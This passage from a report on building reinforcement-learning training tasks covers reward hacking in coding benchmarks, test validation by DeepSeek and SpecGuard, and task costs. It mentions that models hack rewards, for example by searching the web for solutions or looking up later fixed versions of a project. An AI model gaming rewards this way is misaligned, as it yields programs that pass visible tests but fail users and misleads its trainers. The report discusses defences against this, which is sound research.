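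*SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking. Some of it may come from honest mistakes, because a programmer who tests features separately can miss a bug that appears only when the features interact. Either way, the gap shows that a reward based on the visible tests gives full marks to programs that would fail a user, and does so more often on larger projects.

### Building and checking the tasks

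Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task, even though models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year. One founder said that checking a task for loopholes takes many iterations because the automatic grader rarely works at first. A model might search the web for the solution or look up later versions of the project that already contain the fix. Designers therefore still rely on trial and error when rewards are verifiable, but they now revise tests and access rights more than reward weights.

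DeepSeek's paper describes one way to check tests before training. The original tests for 7,655 competitive programming problems were not public, so a language model wrote programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected from the rest tests that known wrong solutions failed. This guards against tests that are too strict or too loose, but it requires a collection of solutions that people have already judged. A new task for a large software project usually has at most one known solution.

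*SpecGuard* looks for conflicts without needing an existing solution. A language model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. If the specification and the tests cannot both hold, Lean can prove the conflict. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system missed 8.1% of the conflicts, while a language model that simply judged whether the task was consistent missed 39.8%. The proof is only about the generated specification, so an error in it could still cause a false alarm.

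Such checking is part of why tasks are expensive. Several interviewees put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and said a complex software task could cost $20,000. Building the surrounding environment can cost much more. A simulated website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. The interviewees said that managing experts and controlling quality were hard, but that finding experts was not especially hard. One researcher worried about contractors who let a language model do their work.

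Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that saving money on tasks is a mistake, because training on a task costs more than making it. Its estimate assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, for a total of $480. Reusing the task in five runs raises this to $2,400. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. It also attributes the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, whose paper reports 16. With 16 attempts, the total for five runs would be $600, which is within the range of prices for the task itself.

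Training a model for a narrow task can be much cheaper. In *How to Train Your Agent*, a talk by another vendor, Corbitt describes a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions about a user's email. It reached 96% accuracy, compared with 90% for o3. He estimates that training took about $80 of computing and a week of an engineer's time.
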